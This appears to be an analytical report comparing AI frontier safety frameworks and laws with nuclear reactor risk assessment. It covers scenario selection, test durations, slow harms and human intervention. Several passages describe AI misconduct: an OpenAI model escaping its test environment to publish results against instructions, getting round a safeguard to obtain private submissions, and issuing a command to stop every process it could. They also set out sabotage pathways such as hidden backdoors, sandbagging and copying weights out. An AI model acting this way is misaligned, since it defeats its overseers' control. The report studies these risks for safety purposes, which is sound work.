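In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But the new document has four risk categories: cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes influence operations and election interference, which made up much of the persuasion category OpenAI had removed a year earlier.

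OpenAI says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of its four categories and sorts models into tiers of capability. For the fourth, manipulation, it has no tiers and calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing a model beforehand. That may be right for a covert propaganda campaign, which investigators can recognise from the behaviour of many accounts. OpenAI's approach also means that the framework names no level of manipulative skill at which the company would hold back a model.

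Similarly, nuclear weapons belong to the CBRN category, but OpenAI says it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, and it describes the upper tiers in terms of those threats. A reader who compared only the category headings would overestimate how much the two OpenAI frameworks differ.

### Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly inspired its criteria. The February 2025 version of Meta's framework had four criteria: an outcome had to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Measurability was not a separate criterion, but the definition of "plausible" had a similar effect because it required at least one threat scenario that Meta could simulate. Meta used these criteria to select two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. In 2026 it replaced the document with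 an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which added loss of control.

Google DeepMind searches for scenarios deductively, as reactor analysts do, and publishes no comparable checklist. In its Frontier Safety Framework, it identifies paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capability a model would need to play its part. It calls the resulting thresholds critical capability levels.

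In September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and so cause additional harm on a severe scale. The two developers reached opposite decisions about much the same danger, probably more because of their selection rules than because of the evidence, since Google DeepMind had no rule that excluded a harm for being slow.

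Anthropic also changed its list in October 2024. It removed autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running) from the thresholds that automatically required stronger safeguards, and made it a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. That version of its policy had thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research. It had none for cyberattacks, though Anthropic said it would keep investigating them.

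For a model that could automate much of AI research, Anthropic's policy required an argument as well as tests. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes the requirement that the company identify "the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals" and explain how it has reduced them to acceptable levels. This wording openly allows the company to select risks, but leaves it to decide which ones count as immediate or relevant. An outsider can check OpenAI's criteria more easily, by taking an excluded harm and asking which criterion it fails.

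### Anthropic's pathways to harm

Anthropic used this kind of argument in its sabotage risk reports, including a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means a model using its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with those systems, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The report examines the pathways to such a catastrophe one at a time. A model might deliberately do safety research badly, hide backdoors in code, or tamper with the data used to train its successors. It might copy itself out of the company, or run inside the company without permission. It might sabotage research at another AI developer or distort decisions in a major government.

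These pathways resemble scenarios more than OpenAI's capability categories do, because each has an actor, a place and a series of steps. The analyst can therefore ask which safeguard would have to fail. To copy itself out, the model would have to complete three steps, each of which someone might notice: get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), move a very large file past the company's network controls, and find computers to run on.

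Anthropic's report excludes misuse by people because it defines sabotage as the result of the model's own misaligned conduct. A terrorist's request for help with a pathogen, for example, belongs in a separate assessment. Anthropic also argues that the model has no consistent, dangerous hidden goals and has limited ability to pursue a complicated plan unnoticed. If these claims are true, they also make pathways missing from the report's list less likely, so Anthropic's case does not depend entirely on the list being complete.

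This gives some protection against omitted scenarios, which a reactor's list of accidents does not, but it makes the argument depend on a few claims about the model's character. If the model does have a hidden goal, both the listed and unlisted pathways become more dangerous at once. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed after reviewing the report. METR's agreement is stronger evidence than the company's own conclusion, though a reviewer who starts from the developer's list may overlook the same things.

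Some dangers lie outside any list of what a model might do. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises proposals to make deployment depend on a safety case. It points out that thieves could steal an AI company's algorithmic discoveries and use them to cause harm even if the company never built a dangerous model. Anthropic's pathways would not cover this theft either. Covering it would require a safety case for the whole company, including its offices, staff and computers.

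### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Safety cases for deployment also come too late for harm during development. The UK AI Security Institute argued in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging earlier, during model development, and that existing practices had not kept up. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 address one part of development, reinforcement learning.

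The Indian Express describes three technical layers:

- **Alignment training** is meant to stop the model from learning bad behaviour. Developers check the training data, penalise the model for exploiting flaws in its tasks, and track whether it recognises when it is being tested.
- **Containment** is meant to keep a model that does misbehave inside its test environment. Developers attack their own systems to find gaps, including any outside service the model could touch during training, such as a stored copy of web pages.
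- **Monitoring** is meant to detect misaligned actions as they happen. Developers also keep records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

Each layer corresponds to a stage in one broad scenario, in which a model learns to pursue its reward in an unintended way, acts outside its environment, and goes unnoticed. A scenario in which a well-behaved model gives a customer dangerous assistance is outside the guidelines' scope, so they help much less with it.

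One recommendation extends beyond a model's own training run to its later uses. OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace all of these uses if the model turns out to be misaligned, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The model may have written training data for another model or graded that model's answers. If nobody kept track, the first model's faults could pass to the second, and the second model's safety case might not mention them.

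The review process has two features that bear on omitted scenarios. One is a dissenting report, which OpenAI also calls a pre-mortem. In a pre-mortem, people assume that a project has already failed and explain how it happened. Someone whose task is to explain the failure has a reason to look beyond the scenarios in the main safety case. (Teller's committee did something similar when its members tried to think of a worse accident than the designer had.)

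The other feature is that any senior reviewer who is unconvinced can veto the training run. The reviewers include the head or vice-president of research responsible for the run, the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI also proposes that the research managers in charge should be held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident. This gives the managers a reason to take safety seriously, but it could also give them a reason to prefer a short list of dangers that they can show they have dealt with.

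Suppose each of three reviewers has an even chance of spotting a given weakness in the argument. If they judged independently, the chance of all three missing it would be 0.5³, or one in eight. But they read the same document, so all three may overlook a missing scenario for the same reason, and the vetoes then add little. The dissenting report matters more then, provided its writer has enough time and access to find something new.

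OpenAI's guidelines include a heading on the completeness of the residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards. Commenting on that heading, thezvi says he continues to "worry about the enumeration pattern", the habit of listing dangers and answering them one by one. He would like the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too. He also wants developers to record a misalignment incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. Otherwise the record would omit the scenarios in which safeguards succeeded, and reviewers would lose the best evidence of which failures to expect.

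The later stages, internal use and release, have their own reviews. OpenAI relies most on containment and monitoring in the research stage, when it is least sure of the model's alignment. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of senior staff, "may" review decisions about whether the protections are sufficient. A scenario that begins in one stage and ends in another, such as a flaw that a model acquires in training but shows only when customers use it, could therefore go through several reviews without clearly being the responsibility of any of them.

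### What the laws count as a catastrophe

California, New York and the European Union all require developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks. They define the harms that matter but largely leave the choice of scenarios to developers.

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. A scenario must meet both conditions, so a hundred deaths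 caused by mistakes in a model's medical advice would fall outside the definition.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The definition covered harm from CBRN weapons and from conduct by a model that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The harm did not have to come from a single incident. Lawmakers later amended the act to follow California's law closely.

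The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets no minimum number of deaths for a risk to be analysed. A company that signs it must always assess four specified risks, the same four that appear in OpenAI's governance framework. It must also search for others, considering threats to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk it identifies, the company must develop "appropriate" scenarios, and it decides how many and in how much detail.

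A company can't drop manipulation from the fixed list just because it is hard to test. The open search is meant to catch what the list omits, but it is harder to enforce because a company can honestly report that it looked and found nothing. Meta declined to sign the Code, though the AI Act still applies to it.

| Document | Deaths or injuries | Financial loss | Must it be a single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
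| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | $1 billion or more | No |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | No |

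The differences affect which scenarios a team analyses. A cyberattack on a hospital network that killed 200 people would exceed California's threshold but fall far below the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A poisoning that killed 10 people and seriously injured 200 would meet California's definition but not the figure in OpenAI's governance framework, which covers only deaths. OpenAI gives that figure as one example within a broader definition of severe harm, so it can still consider the poisoning under that framework. But a team that used the figure as its cut-off would drop a scenario that the statute covers.

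### One incident or three hundred

In SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, the words "single incident" can matter more than the numbers. For example, an unsupervised AI agent might run a fraud over one weekend and take $15,000 from each of 100,000 people, a total of $1.5 billion. Because one agent caused the loss in one campaign, it would probably count as a single incident of theft, and the risk of it would be a catastrophic risk under the law.

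Now suppose that 300 unrelated criminals each set up an agent with the same model and leave it to run. Each agent takes $15,000 from about 333 people, or roughly $5 million per agent. The total loss is again about $1.5 billion, but if each criminal's fraud counts as a separate incident, each is only about 0.5% of the threshold. A developer could then leave the scenario out of its catastrophic risk assessment, even though the same capability in the same model caused the same loss.

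This is the same problem as the long pipe divided into 40 sections, and grouping all frauds that exploit the same weakness in a model would solve it. The California statute does not define "a single incident", so a developer could defend reading the term to cover the whole group, but nothing in the definition clearly requires that reading.

There are still reasons to require a single incident. Investigators can usually establish what the model did in one incident and whether it made a material difference. Losses spread over years and thousands of users have many causes, and the harms connected with almost any widely used product would exceed $1 billion if the law added them all up. A law about catastrophes also needs some way to exclude ordinary harms, and other laws already deal with fraud, unsafe products and deceptive business practices.

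That argument works well for unrelated harms, but less well for the 300 frauds, because the developer could prevent all of them with one change to the model. The EU Code would require a company to consider the frauds in its search for further risks, since a harm can qualify there because of how widely it spreads. The company could still conclude that the risk was not systemic.

### Does "net new" keep the right scenarios?

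The case for the net new criterion is that safeguards have drawbacks, so they should go where they make a difference. If a library book explains how to pick a lock, a model that refuses to explain it prevents very little crime and hinders people with legitimate reasons to ask, such as locksmiths. The criterion also directs attention to the dangers society is least prepared for, since police forces, hospitals and insurers already have experience with older ones.

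Whether an outcome counts as net new depends heavily on how the analyst describes it. Criminals could run a large telephone fraud in 2021, so "a large telephone fraud" is not net new. A fraud on the same scale by one person with $1,000 may well be. OpenAI's definition allows for this by including the actor, the scale and the cost. But an analyst can still exclude a scenario by describing it broadly, or keep it by adding detail until it becomes new.

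The baseline can also move. Suppose an untrained person has a 1% chance of making a certain weapon with the tools of 2021, and each new generation of models multiplies that chance by 1.5. After eight generations, the chance is about 26%. A developer that reacts only when the chance doubles would never react if it compared each model with the one before. If it compared every model with the tools of 2021, it would react at the second generation, when the chance reaches 2.25%.

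OpenAI keeps its baseline from rising by fixing the date. Its threshold for biological and chemical weapons refers to the tools available in 2021, and its threshold for self-improvement refers to how productive its researchers were in 2024. SB 53 has a different safeguard, which is that it excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form only if the source is not a foundation model (a large model that people adapt to many uses). A developer therefore cannot excuse its model by pointing to a rival's chatbot, but it might be able to point to a website that had copied the chatbot's answers, so the baseline could still rise.

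Using a fixed date also causes a problem, because the conditions of 2021 get harder to reproduce every year. To measure how much a model helps, researchers would compare people who have the model with people who have only the older tools. But search engines now show answers written by AI, and many of the participants will have learned from chatbots. Researchers may also credit the model with progress that came from elsewhere, such as cheaper laboratory equipment.

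OpenAI also considers the baseline at a later stage. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own, because an attacker who can use an unprotected model gains little from a protected one. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm the facts and find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

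These conditions should prevent a race in which each company undercuts the next, but they tie the minimum to the behaviour of the least careful developer. Once that developer has raised the risk for everyone, the first condition is easy to meet. If ten companies reasoned this way about one careless rival, each could truthfully say that its own reduction hardly mattered, yet an attacker would have eleven weakly protected models to try instead of one. Requiring each company to assess what would happen if the others did the same would make the condition on overall risk much stronger.

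### Does "measurable" drop the wrong ones?

The main reason for requiring that a risk be measurable is that a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Without a test, the decision to release a model would depend on who argued best, and outsiders could not check it. This is a good reason to use the requirement when deciding which evaluations to run, but using it to decide which dangers matter is harder to defend. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong".

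OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its research category partly because nobody can fully study their development without access to classified information. It also mentioned physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. Those barriers are a reason to think the risk is low, but the secrecy only makes OpenAI less certain about how large the risk is.

Some harms are hard to measure because the effect on each person is small, even though the total is large. Suppose a chatbot shifts the votes of 1% of the people who discuss an election with it. If 20 million voters do so, that is 200,000 votes, enough to decide a close contest. A developer who tested the chatbot on 500 people, with another 500 for comparison, would almost certainly fail to detect the effect, because chance alone would typically produce a difference of about three percentage points between the groups. To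 have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, the developer would need about 39,000 people in each group.

The first of OpenAI's two answers to the objection is the research category, where it can keep a capability listed instead of dropping it. But its commitments there are less definite. OpenAI's tracked categories have thresholds, some of which require it to halt further development. By contrast, for long-range autonomy, a research category, the company will decide on deployment safeguards as the category matures, under its framework.

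OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations did not capture. OpenAI discovered the failures during limited internal use, paused access, and built new evaluations from what it had seen. This supports its view that some tests can come only from experience. It also shows that in at least one area close to a research category, OpenAI could measure the problem only after the failures had happened.

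OpenAI's second answer is to be cautious when it cannot measure a model's ability reliably. If a model may be deliberately underperforming on a test, OpenAI proposes either finding a better way to draw out its ability or using a conservative upper bound on its score. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Reactor engineers do much the same when they assign a pessimistic failure rate to a component they lack data on.

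The cautious rule keeps a hard-to-measure danger in the analysis, but OpenAI applies it only within categories it already tracks. Extending it to every conceivable harm would be impractical, because a developer could never rule them all out and would have to treat every model as dangerous. It seems workable to extend the rule only to risks that have a plausible path to severe harm and meet every criterion except measurability. For those risks, the developer could assume that the capability is present and ask whether the safeguards would still be enough. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI could ask government specialists with the necessary clearance to set the upper bound, then use it without seeing the secrets behind it.

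## How long must a scenario be followed, and may slow ones be dropped?

Analysts also leave scenarios out of a safety case by how they treat time. They stop following each scenario at some point and assume nothing more goes wrong. They may also drop harms that develop slowly. The case itself eventually goes out of date, and it does not cover anything that happens after that.

For example, a company might let an AI agent work on its software for a week. If testers only watched it for a day at a time, they have no direct evidence of how it behaves after the first day. If the agent's code makes the product slightly less secure each month, a rule that leaves out slow harms could exclude the problem from the analysis. If the company retrains the agent in spring, a safety case written in winter describes the model as it was before retraining.

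### The 24-hour mission time

In a reactor PRA, the mission time is how long a safeguard has to keep working after an initiating event. *Prolonged available time and safe states* (Tyrväinen, Karanta and colleagues, 2019), a review for the Nordic nuclear industry, found that most PRAs use 24 hours for most safety functions, and that analysts often take the figure from earlier studies without working out how long the plant needs. The NRC's risk assessment handbook also gives 24 hours. But after a pipe break, a low-pressure pump might have to run for only one hour before another form of cooling takes over for the remaining 23. After a loss of grid power, analysts have used anything from 2 to 72 hours.

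How long a scenario is followed has a large effect on the result. If a backup generator fails at a constant rate of 0.001 an hour once it is running, the chance that it fails within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−0.001*t*), which is 2.4% for 24 hours and 6.9% for 72.

The effect is larger for a plant with a spare generator. If the plant has two such generators and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.056% in 24 hours and 0.48% in 72 hours. Tripling the mission time therefore makes losing all backup power almost nine times as likely.

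These figures assume that nothing is repaired. Analyses covering 24 hours usually assume this because the core would often be damaged before a repair was finished, but it is too pessimistic over three days. If the crew could always repair a failed generator in 12 hours, the chance of both being out of action at once during the 72 hours would be about 0.16%. This is a third of the 72-hour figure without repairs, but still nearly three times the 24-hour figure.

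A longer analysis needs more assumptions. Repair time, for example, depends on what broke and whether the plant has the spare part, and Tyrværinen's team found that probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) seldom model repairs.

Tyrväinen and colleagues report, from an earlier American study, that 72 hours is the practical maximum for following a scenario. Beyond that, simulations become less accurate, and people are more likely to have ended the accident in some way the analysts did not model.

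### When an analyst may stop

The better reason to stop following a scenario is that the plant has reached a safe stable state, meaning it will stay safe without further urgent action. Definitions of this state vary. The 2009 edition of the ASME/ANS standard required only that conditions in the cooling system be controllable at or near the desired values. Finland's regulator requires that the reactor be shut down and no longer under pressure, with the removal of its remaining heat secured. Tyrväinen and colleagues found almost no numerical criteria. In practice, analysts often check only whether the core is damaged within the fixed period.

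A plant can pass that check and still be heading for an accident. For example, a reactor's emergency cooling might draw on a tank with 30 hours of water. At hour 24 the core is covered and its temperature is steady, so a 24-hour analysis counts the scenario as a success, but the tank is empty six hours later. The analyst would have seen the problem by also checking the tank's water level.

A 2016 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international nuclear safety standards, covers this case. It requires the safety functions to work throughout the mission time, with compelling evidence that the plant will not lose them soon afterwards. If the plant has not reached a safe stable state by the end of the mission time, the analyst can count the scenario as damage, follow it for longer, or add the actions that would make the plant safe. A European research project,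 which Tyrväinen and colleagues also cite, proposed a test in which any threat to the final state should require "additional, independent events". The plant with the tank fails this test because nothing new has to go wrong for the water to run out.

Some newer reactors, including the AP1000, have passive safety systems, which use forces such as gravity instead of powered pumps. Their designers claim these systems can keep the plant safe for 72 hours. After that, the analysis continues under different rules. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Nonsafety Systems for Passive Advanced Light Water Reactors* (2014), the plant must get through the next four days with equipment and supplies already on site, and can rely on deliveries only after the seventh day. The equipment for those four days need not meet every standard for safety equipment, but it must be ready to connect and able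 to withstand the design earthquake, high winds and floods.

For these plants, NRC staff count a shutdown condition as safe even if the coolant averages 420°F (about 216°C), a temperature at which water stays liquid only under pressure. They expect the passive cooling system to bring the plant to that condition within 36 hours. Finland's regulator would probably call this a "controlled" state, which is one step short of a safe one.

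### Following an AI agent

AI developers have no standard mission time, although agents can now work unsupervised for days or weeks. OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-running model shows why the length of a test matters.

In one evaluation, the model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on the company's internal chat system, but the contest's instructions were to publish them. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted test environment and then published its result. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. If evaluators had ended the test after 50 minutes, they would have recorded the new model as contained.

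In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A safeguard blocked its first attempt, but the model found a way around it. OpenAI observed that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not. It also found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions during long runs. An agent may therefore be more dangerous in its tenth hour than in its first, even with the same task and tools.

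OpenAI trained the model to retain its instructions and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

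This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI reduced the failures it knew about. It is weaker evidence about new ones, since the replays started from past incidents and OpenAI gave no figures. The severity ratings are also worth rechecking. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, and the command did no harm because it timed out. Reactor analysts would want to know what would have happened if the command had worked.

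### What 300 quiet hours can show

Suppose testers run an agent for 300 hours and see no failures. If failures occur at a constant rate of *r* an hour, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−300*r*), which falls to 5% when *r* is 3.0 / 300, or about 0.01. The testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1% an hour.

An agent that failed at that rate would have a 21% chance of at least one failure in a 24-hour run and a 51% chance in a 72-hour run. The testers would need about 21,500 hours without a failure, or roughly 300 complete runs, to show with the same confidence that a 72-hour run has less than a 1% chance of failure.

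Developers can collect those hours much faster than reactor engineers could. A hundred copies of the agent would need only nine days. But hours of use accumulate just as quickly. A company running 1,000 agents at once would pass 300 hours in 18 minutes.

The calculation's weakest point is that it also treats all hours as equal. Kee and Cheng, in *Reassessing Nuclear Risk Assessment Using Marked Point Processes and Discrete-Event Simulation*, criticise reactor PRA for relying on "memoryless" initiating events, whose chance of occurring in the next hour does not depend on what has happened so far. The assumption is worse for an agent that keeps trying. If a model needs an hour to find a way out, 600 half-hour tests will give 300 hours without an escape, and adding more half-hour tests will not reveal the failure.

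Some tests have to last as long as the longest run the developer intends to allow. Alternatively, the developer could limit runs to the length it has tested, but that works only if each run starts afresh. An agent that reads notes left by an earlier run may continue where that run stopped.

### Which AI end states are stable?

Stopping an agent does not always end the scenario. OpenAI quickly withdrew the contest entry that its model had published, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7. The leak seems to have done no harm, but OpenAI could not have reversed it if the published material had been dangerous.

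The test of additional, independent events can help to sort AI end states, as in these examples.

| State when the agent stops | What could still cause harm | Safe and stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Its access is withdrawn and it has left nothing outside the test environment | A new failure, such as somebody restarting it without safeguards | Yes, if the records are complete |
| It has copied passwords that still work | Anybody who finds the copy can use them | Only once staff have changed the passwords |
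| Its code is running in a product | A flaw in the code can take effect at any time | Only once staff have checked or removed the code |
| It has published private information, since taken down | People who saw the information can go on using it | No |
| It has copied model weights to an outside computer | Whoever controls the computer can run the model and train away its refusals | No |

Copied weights are the clearest case of a scenario that is hard to follow to its end. The developer can't recall them, and the model may become more dangerous as people build better tools for it. Analysts would have to forecast what strangers will do with the model for years.

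Analysts can avoid that by counting the copying itself as the damage, as a reactor PRA does with core damage. A developer could set a limit on the chance of losing control of the weights, and leave the consequences to a separate analysis. For the passwords and the code, the developer could instead follow the scenario until staff have cleaned up, and include the chance that they miss something.

### Dropping slow events from a reactor analysis

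Reactor analysts may drop some events because they are slow. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) reports that the IAEA's guide lets analysts screen out an external hazard that develops slowly if there are enough time and resources to deal with its effects on the plant. The ASME/ANS standard has an exemption for slow events inside the plant, but to use it the analyst must show with a high degree of certainty, supported by calculations, that staff would detect and correct the problem before it forced the plant to shut down.

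The argument comes down to a comparison of times:

time to notice + time to correct < time until correction no longer works

A plant might draw its cooling water from a river where silt builds up around the intake by 2 centimetres a week. The pumps would fail once the silt had risen by 60 centimetres, which would take 30 weeks. Staff measure the silt every month, and a dredger needs six weeks to arrive and clear it. Noticing and correcting the problem would take at most about 11 weeks, so the analyst has a good case for dropping this scenario.

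The analyst must also check that the calculation fits the site. For external hazards, the ASME/ANS standard requires analysts to document what they exclude and to confirm the reason for each exclusion with a walkdown, an inspection of the plant and its surroundings. At the river, they might find a steep bank just upstream that could collapse overnight and bury the intake. They would then have a fast event to analyse, even though the gradual build-up would still be slow.

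These rules have gaps. The Nuclear Energy Agency found that the documents it surveyed almost never accounted for uncertainty in screening. In the river example, the exemption would still apply if the estimate were wrong by a factor of two. But if the silt rose by 6 centimetres a week, the plant would have only ten weeks, and the exemption would no longer apply.

### Do AI developers require the same proof?

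Like the reactor exemption, the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion that OpenAI and Meta adopted drops slow harms that people could still correct, but it requires the developer to prove much less.

Before dropping a hazard, reactor analysts have to show that staff will notice the problem and correct it in time. Under OpenAI's and Meta's criteria, the companies can drop a harm because a remedy is feasible, even if nobody has the job of applying it. Neither company's criterion requires a named warning sign, a deadline or a calculation. Reactor analysts also drop one hazard at one plant after examining that plant, whereas OpenAI and Meta used their criteria to choose whole categories of risk before they had a particular model or use to examine.

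The looser rule has some merit. A developer that hosts its own model can change it for all users within hours, whereas a reactor owner cannot change a plant that quickly. Slow harms also give courts, regulators and researchers time to respond, and a company that tried to analyse every gradual social change would have little time left to analyse sudden catastrophes.

A harm can build up slowly and then suddenly become permanent. An influence campaign might run for months before an election, with plenty of time to expose it, but exposing it after people have voted may not change the result. The time left before the vote is therefore what matters. A developer that relies on monitoring to catch such campaigns, as OpenAI proposes for manipulation, would need to show that it usually finds them early enough for somebody to act.

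A slow scenario could sometimes meet the reactor standard. For example, hospitals across a country might use a model to read scans, and doctors might lose practice as a result. Suppose doctors working without the model now find 90% of tumours, and this share falls by 3 percentage points a year. If the health service considers 80% the lowest safe figure, it has a little over three years to act. A yearly test of doctors working without the model might reveal the decline within two years, and retraining might take another year, so the harm would barely qualify as correctable. If the share fell by 5 points a year, it would reach 80% after two years, and retraining would come too late.

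Nobody could make that argument without the yearly test. A developer that wants to drop a slow harm could be asked to name the measurement that would reveal it, the person who would act on the result, and the last date when acting would still work. If it can't, it has no good reason to treat the harm as correctable.

### How long the safety case itself lasts

A safety case also needs a period of validity. Buhl and colleagues give two years as an example, but they recommend that developers revise the case when something important changes. If the case relies on a model refusing harmful requests at a certain rate, the developer should measure the actual rate after release. Reasons to revise the case would include a new technique for defeating the refusals or a large improvement in the model's abilities.

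OpenAI has adopted some of this in its Frontier Governance Framework. When it accepts the risk from a model, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, it promises to update its published report if it has reasonable grounds to believe the justification has been materially undermined. Its examples are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses that increase the risk, and a serious incident.

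OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. That is far more often than the five-year limit for risk evaluations under Part 53, as it should be for a technology that changes so quickly. But OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the EU Code.

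The first exception could miss a change in the model's surroundings. A model with the same abilities becomes more dangerous if thousands of companies connect it to their payment systems. OpenAI's other promise covers increased risk from integrations into its own systems, but OpenAI may know much less about what its customers have built. The second exception makes sense if the new model replaces the old one, but if customers keep using both, the old model still needs a valid safety case.

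In 2024, Carlan and colleagues proposed a more automatic system called a dynamic safety case. It links claims in the case to measurements from the system in use, so that software can flag a claim when the evidence no longer supports it and help people revise the argument. For example, a case might assume that a model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests. If the measured rate fell to 99.5%, five times as many dangerous requests would be getting through. An automatic check would detect this sooner than a six-monthly review.

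Such a system can monitor only claims that somebody has found a way to measure. The developer also has to decide in advance whether the model will stay in use while staff revise the case after a claim fails, and for how long.

An expiry date is useful only if the developer can end the use that the safety case covers. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not weights that people have downloaded. A two-year safety case for releasing weights would therefore expire while people could still use the model. The developer would have to argue that the release was safe for as long as anyone might run the model, including with tools developed after it wrote the case.

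## When may a safety case count on people to intervene?

An analyst who leaves a slow scenario out of the analysis assumes that somebody will notice the problem and fix it in time. Safety cases often make the same assumption about fast scenarios, where it is harder to defend. A reactor crew may have an hour to restore cooling, while the person on call at an AI company may have anywhere from a few minutes to a day to stop an escaped agent, depending on what the agent does next.

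Assumptions about human intervention have a large effect on the result. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100 years and damages the core unless the crew steps in. This fault adds 10⁻⁵ a year to the core damage frequency if the crew fails once in 1,000 times, but 10⁻³ if the crew fails once in ten. Because the estimate can change this much with no change to the plant, regulators have rules on when a designer may take credit for human action (count on it in the analysis).

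### Grace periods

The simplest rule sets a grace period, the time after an initiating event during which safety must not depend on human action. The IAEA's safety glossary gives typical values from 20 minutes to 12 hours. A grace period of 30 minutes is common for actions in the control room. ONR's principles call for automatic protection against faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, and German designers have long followed a 30-minute rule.

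In the first minutes of an accident, dozens of alarms may sound at once, and the crew's first explanation can easily be wrong. The designer has to show that the plant would be safe during the grace period even if the crew did nothing, though they may still act. Designers gain this time with automatic pumps, passive systems, or slack, such as a larger tank of water.

In the United States, the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum times that a designer should allow before counting on a manual safety action. Earlier editions allowed the crew roughly 5 to 20 minutes to notice and diagnose an event, with more time for rarer and more severe events. They added time for each switch or valve, and allowed about 30 minutes for work outside the control room. If the action was needed sooner, the designer had to automate it.

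A safety case cannot count on people to intervene just because they would have enough time. In 1997 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent plant owners a notice listing what its reviewers look for when a plant relies on operators in place of automatic equipment. The crew needs reliable instruments to show that action is necessary and, afterwards, that it has worked. They must have a written procedure, have trained in it, and be able to reach the equipment, perhaps through heat or radiation. The reviewers also consider whether the crew could recover from a mistake and how long that would take.

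Analysts then compare the time available with the time required:

time left for diagnosis = time until damage − time until the alarm − time to carry out the action

For example, a leak might damage the core after 60 minutes. If the alarm sounds after 5 minutes and closing the right valve takes 15, the crew has 40 minutes to work out what is wrong. If the alarm sounds only after 25 minutes, they have 20.

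### How the chance of error falls with time

Human reliability analysis is the part of a PRA that estimates how likely people are to make errors. Its best-known method is THERP (the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia National Laboratories set it out in NUREG/CR-1278, a 1983 handbook for the NRC. The handbook gives a curve for the probability, over time, that a control-room crew has not yet diagnosed an abnormal event.

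| Time available for diagnosis | Chance that the crew fails to diagnose the event |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 |
| 60 minutes | 0.0001 |
| About a day | 0.00001 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes, every extra 10 minutes cuts the chance of failure tenfold. The next tenfold reduction takes another half-hour, and the one after that most of a day. In the leak example, the late alarm raises the chance of failure from less than 0.001 to 0.01.

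These figures rest largely on expert judgement, because real accidents are too rare to supply the data. The handbook gives an uncertainty of a factor of ten in each direction at 30 minutes. The figures also describe a trained crew in a control room, with alarms and procedures designed for the events in question.

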